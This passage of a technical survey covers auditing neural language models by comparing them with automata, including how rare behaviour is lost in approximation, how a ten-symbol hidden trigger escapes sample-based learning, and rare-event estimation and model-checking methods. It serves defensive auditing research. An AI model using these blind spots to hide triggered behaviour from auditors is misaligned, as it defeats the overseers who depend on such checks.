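Limiting the length of the strings makes the problem decidable but not necessarily practical. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that comparing a network and an automaton on all strings of up to m symbols is EXP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time. The time is measured against the number of digits in m, so the result is less restrictive for short strings. Their proof uses a one-symbol alphabet, for which a program only has to run the network for m steps. But with two symbols and m = 50, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ strings to check.

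A network is consistent if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to one, which means it has zero probability of running forever. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that, for a consistent network and a probabilistic automaton, a program can decide whether any string's probability differs between the two by more than c. The program lists strings one by one, compares their probabilities in the two machines, and keeps a running total for each machine. Once both totals reach 1 − c, no remaining string can have a probability above c in either machine, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. Pruned probability trees use similar sums to give certified intervals for the probability of an event.

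An auditor may not know whether a network is consistent, since Chen and colleagues prove that no program can decide this for every network. Training does not guarantee consistency either, as they show with a two-layer network that is inconsistent even though further training would not change it. Even for consistent networks, no computable formula limits the length of the most probable string, so the program may have to list strings for an unpredictable time.

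The comparison is also hard when the strings have a maximum length. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is then NP-hard, even for LSTMs, GRUs and networks whose numbers have only two bits. The difficulty in their proof comes from the automaton, because the network's output does not depend on its hidden state. The automaton is nondeterministic, and the probability it assigns to a string of 0s and 1s depends on how many conditions of a logical formula the string satisfies. The proof therefore does not show that comparing a network with a deterministic automaton is equally hard.

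A small maximum difference in probability per string would not be enough for most audits. Suppose an automaton generates 512 permitted strings with equal probability and never generates any of 512 forbidden ones. A network could give each forbidden string a probability of 0.0009 and each permitted string 0.0009 less than the automaton does. Each string's probability then differs by only 0.0009, but the network generates a forbidden string 46% of the time.

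The undecidability results apply to programs that must give a correct answer for every network. They do not rule out a proof for one particular network, such as one whose hidden vectors provably stay close to the states of an automaton.

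## Where approximation loses rare behaviour

An automaton can match its model on nearly every string and still miss a behaviour that the model shows on one string in a million. Builders often accept this loss because rare cases take many states to represent and hardly affect accuracy, but an auditor may be checking the model to find those cases.

### Frequency thresholds

Kempe deliberately left rare cases out of his s-type transducers. He could choose to store the tagging of a stretch of text only if that stretch occurred a minimum number of times in the training text. He reasoned that rare stretches would enlarge the transducer without adding much accuracy. In his 1997 tests, a transducer built from 100,000 words had 4,709 states. Dropping the stretches that occurred only once reduced it to 476 states and lowered accuracy by 0.29 percentage points, or about 58 of the 19,934 test words.

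In 1998, Kempe also measured agreement with the HMM. These are the results for 36 tags, with stretches taken from a million words and an n1 machine filling the gaps:

| Minimum count | States | Accuracy | Agreement with the HMM | Test words tagged differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,419 | 97.33% | 99.90% | about 20 |
| 8 | 329 | 96.12% | 98.15% | about 369 |
| No stored stretches (n1 alone) | 37 | 95.16% | 96.90% | about 618 |

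The 98.15% agreement for the machine with a minimum count of eight is a rate per word, and a single wrong tag can hide a violation in a sentence or create a false one. The test sentences average 22.7 words, so if a share d of words differ, at most 22.7 × d of the sentences contain a difference. The share is that high only if no sentence contains more than one difference. This limit is 42% of sentences for the machine with a minimum count of eight and 2.3% for the full machine. The true share is probably lower, because one wrong tag often causes another, as in "The poor need the money". If the differences were independent, about 35% of sentences would contain at least one for the machine with a minimum count of eight.

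The loss grows with the number of tags. With 74 tags, a minimum count of eight lowered agreement from 99.89% to 97.00%, so up to 68% of sentences could contain at least one difference. With nine tags, agreement fell only to 98.96%.

All of these differences are in stretches that were not stored because they occurred fewer than eight times in a million words, so agreement on those stretches must be well below the average. A stretch that occurs on average once in 200,000 words has an expected count of five in a million words, and an 87% chance of occurring fewer than eight times and not being stored. A service that tags a billion words a day would process that stretch about 5,000 times daily.

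B-type transducers do not favour frequent sequences, so an auditor interested in rare ones has a reason to prefer this type even when both types have the same overall accuracy.

### Averages that hide rare events

Measures of the distance between two distributions can hide rare events too. Suppose a model writes some forbidden phrase in one string in a million, and the automaton gives that event a probability of one in a trillion. The event's term in the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

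10⁻⁶ × log(10⁻⁶ / 10⁻¹²) = 10⁻⁶ × 13.8 ≈ 0.000014 nats

A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. All other strings together can offset about 0.000001 nats of the event's contribution, so the total divergence may be as low as 0.000013 nats even though the automaton's probability for the event is a million times too low. By comparison, the trigram automaton that Suresh and colleagues fitted to an LSTM was about 0.84 nats per word worse than the LSTM at predicting held-out text. Improving the automaton's probability for the event would not visibly change such a result.

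If the automaton gives the phrase zero probability, the true divergence is infinite, but an estimate from sampled strings stays finite until a sample contains the phrase. A sample of 100,000 strings would miss it about 90% of the time.

The total distance Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)| gives a firmer guarantee. Both distributions sum to one, so the total excess of P over Q equals the total excess of Q over P. If the distance is e, each excess is e/2, so the probabilities of any event under P and Q differ by at most e/2. All of that difference may fall on one event. With a distance of 0.001, the automaton might never produce a phrase that the model writes once in 2,000 strings. The distance would have to be below 0.000002 to guarantee that the automaton keeps an event with a probability of one in a million.

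Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, discuss a similar problem in scoring estimates of small probabilities. Their loss for a true probability r and an estimate s is

L(r, s) = ∫ᵣˢ (t − r) / (t + ε)^α dt

With α = 0, this loss is half the squared error, so an estimate of 10⁻¹² for a true probability of 10⁻⁶ has a loss of only 5 × 10⁻¹³. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the same estimate has a loss of about a million, while an estimate that is a million times too high has a loss of 12.8. This asymmetry would suit an auditor who worries more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so Parulekar and Liu add a small positive ε to keep it finite. Their loss can only compare methods on test events whose true probabilities are known, but it shows that whether a missed rare event counts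 depends on the choice of measure.

### Merged states

Learners that treat nearly equal predictions as equal can fail to capture when a rare output occurs. Suppose a model writes a forbidden symbol with probability 0.05 after one unusual prefix and never writes it after any other. With the tolerance of 0.1 that Weiss and colleagues usually use, the learner can merge that prefix with ordinary ones if their other predictions are also close.

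Suppose the unusual prefix accounts for one in 10,000 visits to the merged state. The weight that minimises divergence is the average over all visits, which is 0.05 / 10,000, or 0.000005. The automaton then writes the forbidden symbol as often overall as the model does, but spreads it across all the prefixes that reach the state. After the unusual prefix, the automaton gives the symbol a probability 10,000 times too low. An auditor can therefore use the automaton to estimate how often the symbol occurs, but not to find out which prefix it follows.

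Small errors also multiply along a string. If the model gives each of ten symbols a probability of 0.2 and the automaton gives each 0.1, every prediction is within the tolerance, but the model's probability for the ten symbols together is 1,024 times the automaton's.

Mayr and colleagues replace the tolerance with equal intervals of probability, but this has the same problem. With ten intervals, a symbol the model never writes falls in the same interval as one it writes 9% of the time. Intervals of equal width on a logarithmic scale would separate them, but would probably require many more states.

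### A trigger that sampling misses

In other cases a small automaton could represent the rare behaviour exactly, but the learner never finds it. Suppose a network over five symbols rejects only strings that contain one particular sequence of ten symbols, the trigger. An automaton needs one state to accept every string, and ten more let it track how much of the trigger has appeared and reject once the trigger is complete.

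L* starts with the one-state automaton and needs a counterexample to go further. With ε and δ both set to 0.0005, the sample-size formula for the first equivalence test calls for about 16,600 strings. If each has 20 symbols, the trigger can start at 11 positions, so a random string contains it with probability

11 / 5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000011

The expected number of triggers in the sample is therefore 0.02, and the one-state automaton passes the test about 98% of the time. The test's guarantee is still correct, because the two machines differ on far fewer than 0.05% of strings. The auditor would need to sample about 2.7 million strings for a 95% chance of finding the trigger.

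With a single string containing the trigger, L* could build all the missing states. If the network's other behaviour needs n states instead of one, an automaton that also includes the trigger needs at most 10n + 1 states in total, which is still small. An automaton can therefore represent the rare behaviour, which is lost because the search doesn't find a string containing the trigger.

The search becomes much harder with a language model's vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a random 20-token string contains a given trigger of only three tokens with probability about 10⁻¹³. Searching the network's hidden states, as Weiss and colleagues do, may help if the network stores its progress through the trigger in a way the search can detect, but nothing guarantees that it does.

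### Keeping the lost probability visible

The builder of an automaton can at least record how much probability the construction discards. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) do this in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. They turn a model's possible outputs for one input into a Markov chain, a weighted automaton whose outgoing probabilities sum to one in every state. Each state stands for the text written so far. The program adds a new state for every next token with a probability of at least 0.5% and sends the probability of all other tokens to a sink, a state that paths cannot leave. A path also ends in this sink if its total probability falls below 0.01%. A second sink collects paths still unfinished after 20 tokens, and a third collects those that break the grammar of the output.

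Every path that reaches a complete output in the chain is a real path of the model with its original probability. The chain can therefore only understate the probability of an event that concerns complete outputs. The most it can miss is what went into the sinks, which gives the theorem

P_chain(event) ≤ P_model(event) ≤ P_chain(event) + P(low-probability sink) + P(unfinished) + P(invalid)

The last term is unnecessary if no continuation can repair a broken output, since an invalid path can then never lead to the event.

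Suppose a model plans how to make a metal part. In the chain, plans that obey a given rule have a total probability of 0.941, plans that break it have 0.036, and the low-probability sink has the remaining 0.023. The model therefore obeys the rule with a probability between 0.941 and 0.964, and breaks it with a probability between 0.036 and 0.059.

Spieker and colleagues applied this to a small GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing operations. The model has four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and its input is one of 7,840 possible part descriptions. The rule is that a plan must start with exactly one operation that shapes the part, such as casting, followed by any operations that remove material and then any that finish the surface. They tested eight versions of the model, trained on different shares of the data. The accuracy column gives the share of parts for which always choosing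 the most probable token produces the reference plan:

| Share of data used for training | Accuracy | Probability of complete plans in the chain | Probability in the low-probability sink | Parts certified as at least 90% likely to obey the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 12.8% | 86.3% | 0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 62.9% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 84.5% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 57.6% |
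| 30% | 100% | 94.9% | 5.1% | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 97.4% | 2.6% | 100% |

Accuracy does not distinguish the last three versions, but their sinks hold between 2.6% and 9.3% of the probability. This matters if the factory samples plans at random, because sampled plans can follow the discarded paths, but not if it always uses the most probable token.

For every version trained on at least 10% of the data, the chains contained no plan that broke the rule. Spieker and colleagues point out that the model could still break it, since nobody has examined the plans in the sink. By the theorem, even if every discarded path led to a violation, the version trained on 70% of the data would break the rule at most 2.6% of the time, averaged over the test parts, and the version trained on 15% at most 9.3%.

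The finding of no violations covers very few plans. Each chain for the 70% version has only one complete path, which is usually the plan that the model would produce anyway. The chain has the advantage of giving a certain limit, but sampling would give a similar one with little computation. If 114 sampled plans contained no violations, that would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of plans for that part break the rule.

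The low share of certified parts for the 15% version may only mean that more of its probability is unexamined, so it also does not show that this version breaks the rule more often. The same applies to the tests at higher sampling temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more common. Certified coverage fell sharply at a temperature of 1.3, when more tokens dropped below the threshold.

### Shrinking the sink

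On 200 parts, lowering the threshold from 0.5% to 0.1% to examine more plans had almost no effect. At 0.01%, the sink shrank from 2.5% to 1.9% and then stayed there, even with a lower limit on the probability of whole paths. Spieker and colleagues call the rest irreducible and attribute it to valid alternative plans that are each very unlikely. But the program never followed those paths, so its results cannot show whether the plans are valid.

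They also tried refinement, which ranks the discarded branches by probability and restores the five largest in each round. These are the median sink probabilities for 50 parts before and after five rounds:

| Share of data used for training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.9% | 91.9% |
| 5% | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| 15% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| 30% | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| 70% | 2.7% | 2.1% |

Refinement removed about a quarter of the sink for most versions but had little effect on the least trained one, whose probability was spread over too many branches. None of the medians came near the target of 0.1%.

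If a retained plan breaks a rule, the program can also find the most probable violation with a shortest-path search. In the version trained on 1% of the data, this was a plan that started with five-axis grinding, a finishing operation, before any shaping. It had a probability of 0.35%, and the model would never produce it if it always chose the most probable token.

The second case study used a model that writes molecules as strings of characters. It has 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. A chemistry program checked whether each complete string described a possible molecule. The chains had 13,150 states on average, and each took about eight minutes to build. For 110 of the 200 prompts, the chain contained no valid molecule. For the other 90, complete strings had a total probability of 24.8% on average, and valid molecules 8.4%, so about two thirds of the probability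 of complete strings belonged to invalid ones.

These figures describe only the part of the output that the chain resolved. For the 90 prompts, about 75% of the probability went into the sinks. The model's true probability of writing a valid molecule could therefore be between 8.4% and 83.6%, depending on how much of the probability in the sinks belonged to strings that had already broken the grammar. Spieker and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty to the 20-token limit. But unfinished strings had an average probability of only 1.8% over the 200 prompts, so most of the probability in the sinks must come from other kinds of strings.

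*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) decides which branch to follow by always expanding the most probable unfinished text, rather than by applying a fixed threshold. It updates the interval after each step, and the interval's width is exactly the probability of the outputs not yet resolved. The researchers tested it on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, checking for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic text. It certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based verifier did, with fewer runs of the model.

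Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expanding prefixes can resolve every output above a given probability ε with fewer runs of the model. At each length, at most 1/ε different prefixes can have a probability above ε, so outputs of up to 100 tokens require at most 100/ε runs, or 100 million for ε = 0.000001. The unresolved probability may still be large after those runs. If a model chooses among ten equally likely tokens at every step, every six-token prefix has a probability of one in a million. After 111,111 runs, the program has expanded every prefix more probable than that without resolving any outputs.

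Searching outputs from most to least probable works well for proving that a prompt is dangerous, because common violations turn up early. To prove that a violation has a probability below one in a million, the search must continue until the outputs left unchecked have a total probability below one in a million. This is usually infeasible for long texts with many possible wordings.

### Estimating rare outputs

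An auditor can also search the model directly for rare outputs. Several studies from 2026 estimate the probabilities of such outputs with fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. None compares a model with an automaton, but some of their methods could be adapted to find where the two differ.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, give each text x a score φ(x) and sample texts in proportion to their probability under the model times e^(−λφ(x)). λ determines how strongly the sampling favours low or high scores. The program starts with one text, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new text by a rule that makes the samples follow the weighted distribution. Combining runs with different values of λ and correcting for the bias this weighting introduces gives the probability of each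 score under the original model.

The experiment used TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, and scored its output with a formula for reading difficulty. The method found stories that scored as far more difficult than any in 4.2 million ordinary samples, while generating about the same number of tokens. Some consisted mostly of the syllable "ru", repeated dozens of times. The model assigned these stories a high probability for such unusual texts, although its training data contains nothing similar. An automaton built from ordinary stories would probably not reproduce them.

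An auditor could compare a model with a weighted automaton by scoring each text x with log(p(x)/q(x)), where p is the model's probability and q is the automaton's. The highest scores would go to texts that the model generates much more often than the automaton does. The auditor would have to replace any zero value of q with a small positive number. Dorman and colleagues warn that a score that is zero for almost every text gives the search no direction. The log ratio is a sum over tokens, so it usually changes gradually as the text grows. A high score shows only that the model and the automaton give the text different probabilities, and the auditor would still have to check whether the text breaks a rule.

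The same score would suit a method that redirects the search while the model is still generating text. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many texts with equal weights. At regular intervals, the program sorts the unfinished texts into groups, copies texts in small groups and removes some from large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The final estimate is the total weight of the texts in which the event occurred. It is correct on average with any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it less precise.

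In one test, the rare event was a toxic story, with a probability of about 0.0000124. A run of 14,336 ordinary samples would contain no toxic story 84% of the time. Liu and colleagues' best version, which grouped early texts by the model's hidden vectors and later ones by toxicity, missed the event in 2.9% of 40 runs and was about 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by toxicity alone was less efficient than ordinary sampling, because the first words of a story rarely show how it will end. The reference probability comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million samples, so it is too imprecise to confirm the errors of a few per cent that the researchers report.

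This method takes all its texts from the original model, so an auditor can reuse them if the rule changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling. Their estimates stayed close to the reference value, while two methods that had learned to produce the original event gave estimates about 60% too low.

### Using the automaton to guide the estimate

An automaton can also supply a first estimate for the model's samples to correct. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, assign a number v(y), called a potential, to every unfinished text y. They then estimate the probability of an event as

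v(start) + average over samples of Σ_y [expected v after one more token − v(y)]

The sum runs over every prefix of a sampled text, including the empty one. The expected value uses the model's own next-token probabilities. Once the text has ended, v is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Under mild conditions, the estimate is correct on average for any potential. If v(y) is the model's true probability of the event after y, every correction is zero and a single sample gives the exact answer.

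An automaton could supply v, since linear equations give the probability of the event from each of its states, though Re and colleagues do not use automata for this. For example, the earlier model always writes an even number of a's, but its one-state automaton gives an odd number a probability of 0.4. The correction at each step is −0.1 after an even number of a's and −0.2 after an odd number. Adding these corrections to 0.4 gives an estimate of 0.3 for the empty string, 0 for aa and −0.3 for aaaa. Weighted by the model's probabilities, the estimates for all the strings it can write average to zero, which is the true probability of an odd number.

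In this example, ordinary sampling would give zero every time, so the inaccurate automaton only adds noise. Re and colleagues therefore scale the correction by a coefficient. With the best coefficient, the result is never less precise than the ordinary estimate, although in practice they have to estimate the coefficient from samples.

This method can detect a forbidden token that no sample contains. If the model gives the token a one-in-a-million probability after a common beginning, the correction includes that probability whenever a sample reaches that beginning. But if the event requires ten unusual tokens in a row, the samples will almost never get close enough for the correction to include it. In Re and colleagues' experiments on rare events, potentials learned from samples reduced the variance of Dorman and colleagues' estimates by a median of 12%.

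### Events that are rarer still

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate much smaller probabilities in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by changing the model's weights until the event becomes common. They sample from the changed model and multiply each occurrence of the event by p(x)/p′(x), the ratio of the text's probability under the original model to its probability under the changed one. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 and a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters. For events in which a particular token appears, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. For a typical event of this kind on GPT-2, 95% of runs gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Dorman and colleagues' method found none of the events rarer than about 10⁻⁵ in the same tests.

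The auditor has to specify the event before the search and supply a second measure that guides the changes to the weights. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, this measure might be the probability that the agent writes a delete command. The method can therefore test for behaviour the auditor already suspects, but does not reveal behaviour that nobody has thought of.

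Sampling from the changed model can also miss some of the ways the event happens. If 90% of the event's probability comes from texts that the changed model almost never generates, most runs will give an estimate of about a tenth of the true value, and the samples will still look consistent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights cannot show whether the search has missed such texts.

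These studies hold the prompt fixed and look for rare outputs. Parulekar and Liu instead look for rare inputs that make a small transformer choose a particular next token, which is closer to the problem of finding a trigger. For probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, methods that searched through input strings often found no such input and estimated the probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu's method searches the space of the network's internal vectors. It splits the rare event into more likely steps, each of which brings the vectors closer to producing the token.

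This avoids estimates of zero, but the result depends on how well a simple formula describes the distribution of real vectors. The method also produces no input string. An auditor could take a high estimate as a warning that a trigger exists, but L* would still need a counterexample to build the missing states.

Splitting could make the earlier ten-symbol trigger easy to find if a score rose with every correct symbol. The search would then need ten successive steps, each with a probability of one in five, instead of a single event with a probability of about one in ten million at any given position. A recurrent network has to store its progress through the trigger in its hidden vector, so such a score may exist, but the auditor has to find it without knowing the trigger. If the score changes only when the trigger is complete, splitting has no advantage over ordinary sampling.

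## Running the automaton in place of the model, or beside it

An automaton that misses rare behaviour misleads an auditor only if the original model is still in use. Developers can avoid this problem by running the automaton in place of the model, rebuilding the model in a form that a program can check, or running an automaton beside the model to control its output.

### The automaton as the tagger

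Kempe built his transducers to replace the HMM. When a transducer does the tagging, any rule that a reachability search verifies on it holds for the tagger in use, however often the transducer differs from the HMM. Those differences only make the tagging less accurate.

The working tagger consists of three transducers: a lexicon that turns words into classes, a guesser for words missing from the lexicon, and the one that chooses the tags. An auditor can combine all three and check rules about the words themselves, for example that "the" never gets a verb tag.

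If a search finds a violation, developers can compose the tagger with a correction instead of retraining it. Kempe considered this the main advantage of the conversion and hoped it would raise accuracy above the HMM's, but he left it to future work in both 1997 and 1998.

Karttunen's *The Replace Operator* gives a notation for such corrections. The expression `VERB -> NOUN || DET _` changes a verb tag to a noun tag directly after a determiner. A compiler turns the expression into a transducer by composing six simpler ones, which together bracket the places where the context matches, make the replacement only there, and remove the brackets.

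The toy tagger with states V and N wrongly tagged "all the plans" as DET DET VERB. The correction needs two states, *det* if the tagger has just written DET and *other* if not. Composing the two machines gives this transducer:

| Pair | Input [DET] | Input [NOUN,VERB] |
|---|---|---|
| (V, other) | writes DET, goes to (N, det) | writes VERB, stays at (V, other) |
| (N, det) | writes DET, goes to (V, det) | writes NOUN, goes to (V, other) |
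| (V, det) | writes DET, goes to (N, det) | changes VERB to NOUN, goes to (V, other) |

The last two pairs behave alike, so minimisation merges them. The result is identical to the tagger repaired by hand earlier, and the same search proves that it never writes a verb tag after a determiner.

The auditor has to repeat the search for every other rule too, because a correction can cause new violations. Suppose a tagger labels "people plan trips" as three nouns, and a correction changes a noun to a verb after another noun. If the context is matched against the original tags, the correction changes both "plan" and "trips" and produces two verbs in a row. If it is matched against the corrected tag on the left, only "plan" changes, which is right. Karttunen defines four versions of the operator, which differ in whether they match the context before or after replacement.

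A correction that looks only at tags can also give a word a tag that the lexicon does not allow. Changing ADJ NOUN to NOUN VERB between two determiners would fix the greedy tagger's output for "The poor need the money" but would also make "girl" a verb in "the tall girl the teacher praised". A search can find such cases because the combined machine still reads the classes.

In *Parallel Replacement in Finite State Calculus*, Kempe and Karttunen distinguish obligatory from optional replacement. An optional correction keeps the old output as an alternative, so the search would still find the violation.

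Developers can also learn correction rules from tagged text, as Brill did. *Named Entity Extraction with Finite State Transducers* (2020) uses this method to extract names. Applying R rules one by one to n words can take RCn steps, where C is the number of context tokens. A single deterministic transducer of the kind Roche and Schabes built takes n steps. With 280 rules and four context tokens, the transducer takes one step per word instead of up to 1,120.

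### Rebuilding part of a transformer

No known automaton generates text well enough to replace a large language model. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) instead changes a transformer until a solver can check one of its circuits, a small set of connected components that performs one task. The solver is a program that searches for an input that violates a stated property. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

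The main task is to choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. Somani checks four properties over a fixed list of inputs:

- The circuit gives the same answer as a simple reference program.
- Irrelevant changes to the text do not change the answer.
- Every connection is necessary for at least one input.
- Small changes to the circuit's final vector do not change the answer.

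The last property covers infinitely many vectors, but it reduces to a simple comparison. The circuit scores each token t by taking the dot product of the final vector and a weight vector uₜ, then adding a constant. If every entry of the final vector can change by up to ε, the lead of the right token y over a wrong token t shrinks by at most ε · Σ|u_y − uₜ|. The right token still scores highest if its lead over every wrong token is larger than this bound. For example, a lead of 2 with a sum of 100 allows each entry to change by anything less than 0.02.

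In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, Somani verified all four properties for circuits with three and six connections, on 128 inputs each. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, the attention calculations were too complex for the solver. Somani simplified them, replaced the activation function, and removed the 25 normalisation steps.

A bracket circuit found in this model gave the right answer on 255 of 256 new prompts, and a quotation-mark circuit did so on 511 of 512. A later bracket circuit was right on all 512 prompts, but only because it kept all 144 attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens to use.

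Somani then replaced two heads in the quotation circuit with short programs that select tokens by identity and position. Retraining the whole model restored the right answers, but removing the programs afterwards changed none of them. Removing both original heads had left 1,256 of 1,280 answers right, so the model already had another route to the answer. In the final version, Somani trained only the weights that connect the programs to the rest of the model, so training could not create a new route around them.

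The final circuit has three connections and one program. The solver verified all four properties on the 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The changes to the heads raised the model's perplexity from 24.7 to 25.6.

Somani lists what this does not establish:

- that the original attention worked like the program, or that the unmodified model contains such a circuit
- that the circuit is right on any other prompt (the solver found a counterexample outside the list)
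- anything about brackets at this scale, about choices among the full vocabulary, or about the model as a whole

The proof applies to the circuit with the rest of the model switched off. Somani also ran the full model on all 1,280 prompts, and it answered every one correctly. Running the model is enough to check 1,280 answers, so the solver's main contribution is the result about small changes to the final vector.

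Somani also left the circuit unchanged, trained a small network to imitate it, and compared a program with the imitator. Somani considers this weaker than building the program into the model, because the proof applies only to the imitator. The comparison can still show that an explanation is wrong. A program for quotation marks matched every example used to choose it, but the solver found a three-token input on which the program differed from both the imitator and the circuit.

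### Programs that count

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) work with C-RASP, a small programming language designed to express what transformers can compute. Its programs can count without limit. For example, a program can recognise balanced brackets by counting both kinds, recording an error whenever closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and accepting if there were no errors and the final counts are equal.

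No finite automaton can do this for every depth. But the programs' extra power makes them harder to check, because no algorithm can always decide whether two of them accept the same strings. Jiang and colleagues translate the programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and use an existing checker, which may prove a property, find a counterexample or run out of time.

The method searches for a program by making random changes to a candidate and usually keeping the changes that improve its fit to the examples. The checker then compares the candidate with a reference program, and any counterexample becomes a new example. This resembles L*, except that the checker can sometimes settle the equivalence query. With a limit of 300 seconds, the method found a program proved equivalent to the reference for 15 of 18 languages. When the reference gave only part of the rule and examples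 supplied the rest, the method succeeded for 11.

Jiang and colleagues present C-RASP programs as interpretable surrogates for transformers, but they built the programs from examples and reference programs, not from trained transformers. For the seventh Tomita language, the transformer they trained for comparison was right on only 66.4% of strings of up to 50 symbols, so a correct program must disagree with it on about a third of those strings. A proof about the program is useful if the program replaces the transformer, but it does not apply to the transformer itself.

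The proof also depends on the reference program being correct. The printed program for strings with at least as many a's as b's has its comparison reversed, so it accepts abb and rejects aab. A checker would certify any program with the same error.

### Copying the model block by block

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) converts larger transformers without simplifying them. It copies the weights of each block (one layer of attention and further processing) into a standard format that a small program can run, then issues a certificate that records how closely the copy matches the original on a few prompts. Anyone with the files can repeat the measurements.

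Andric copied all 22 blocks of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. On ten test prompts totalling 251 tokens, the perplexities of the copy and the original were within 0.00006 of each other. Andric certified three blocks of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

The copy has the same weights as the model, so it probably keeps the model's rare behaviour, unlike most automata in this field. But it is as hard to check as the original, and the certificate covers only the tested prompts.

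Andric also proves a theorem, checked by the proof program Lean, that limits the total error of the copy:

total error ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ · ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ Lⱼ

Here εᵢ is the largest error of block i on any input, and Lⱼ is the most that block j can magnify a difference. For the five TinyLlama blocks that Andric reports, the upper limits on Lⱼ range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If every block had the lowest of these values, an error of 0.002 in the first block alone would add more than 10¹⁰⁶ to the bound, whereas the largest error Andric observed was 2.13. The theorem also requires errors measured over all inputs, but Andric measured them only on prompts.

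### An automaton beside the model

Running an automaton beside the model can enforce a rule without any knowledge of how the model works. The earlier rule forbids a 1 followed by an odd number of 0s and then another 1. To enforce it, the system can be set to accept a string only if the network accepts it and an automaton that detects the forbidden pattern does not. The system then never accepts a string that breaks the rule, even if the network accepts 101.

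For a model that writes text, the system could discard outputs that break the rule and try again, but if only one output in 1,000 follows the rule, this takes 1,000 attempts on average. The system could instead block any token that would make the rule impossible to follow. This is fast, but it may leave only continuations that are unlikely under the model. When asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", one such tool wrote an unrelated fragment and attached the phrase to it.

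*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) describes a better method called Ctrl-G. Ideally, the system would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model will satisfy the constraint if it chooses that token. Calculating that chance means adding up the probabilities of all continuations that satisfy the constraint, which is infeasible for a language model but easy for a hidden Markov model (HMM). Ctrl-G therefore trains an HMM on text sampled from the language model and uses it to estimate the chance.

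A deterministic automaton represents the constraint. Let Pₜ(z, s) be the probability of satisfying the constraint when the HMM is in state z and the automaton in state s after t tokens. At the maximum length, P is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The program then works backwards:

Pₜ(z, s) = Σ_z′ a(z′|z) · Σₓ b(x|z′) · Pₜ₊₁(z′, δ(s, x))

As before, a and b are the HMM's transition and emission probabilities, and δ(s, x) is the automaton's next state from state s after token x. Generating n tokens takes time proportional to nmh², where m is the number of transitions in the automaton and h is the number of states in the HMM.

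Suppose two tokens remain and the text must contain "cold". The language model assigns "gets" a probability of 0.1 and "is" a probability of 0.9. If the HMM estimates the chance of "cold" coming next as 0.5 after "gets" and 0.1 after "is", the products are 0.05 and 0.09, so Ctrl-G chooses "gets" 36% of the time. If a poor HMM estimates 0.01 instead of 0.5, Ctrl-G chooses "gets" 1% of the time. With either HMM, the last token must be "cold", because every other token leads to a rejecting state and has a weight of zero. A poor HMM therefore changes which text Ctrl-G writes, but the text still satisfies the constraint.

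Ctrl-G also never chooses a token that rules out every valid continuation. It gives a token positive weight only if the HMM assigns positive probability to some valid continuation, and the next token of that continuation then has a positive HMM estimate at the following step. Generation can get stuck only if no token has a positive estimate at the start, or if the language model gives zero probability to every token that has one. The second case could arise with a sampling rule that keeps only the top few tokens, like the one used with GPT-2 under a guiding automaton.

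Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on TULU2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using an HMM with 32,768 states and about 2 billion parameters. The task was to continue a story or fill a gap in it, often with required phrases or a set length. Human raters judged quality from 1 to 5 without seeing the constraints:

| System | Constraints met, continuing | Constraints met, filling a gap | Quality, continuing | Quality, filling a gap |
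|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2 alone | 23% | 12% | 3.83 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 36% | 4.40 | 3.44 |
| TULU2 with Ctrl-G | 100% | 100% | 4.08 | 3.67 |

An earlier system, GeLaTo, used a smaller HMM and could enforce only keyword constraints. In a test of writing sentences from given keywords, GeLaTo and Ctrl-G both met every constraint, but Ctrl-G's sentences were closer to human-written ones (a BLEU score of 31.5 against 29.0). This fits the argument that the HMM affects the quality of the sentences but not whether they meet the constraints.

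The guarantee covers only what the automaton can recognise. In one test, Ctrl-G steered TULU2 towards using all the numbers given in each of 293 school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points, but only to 28.3%.

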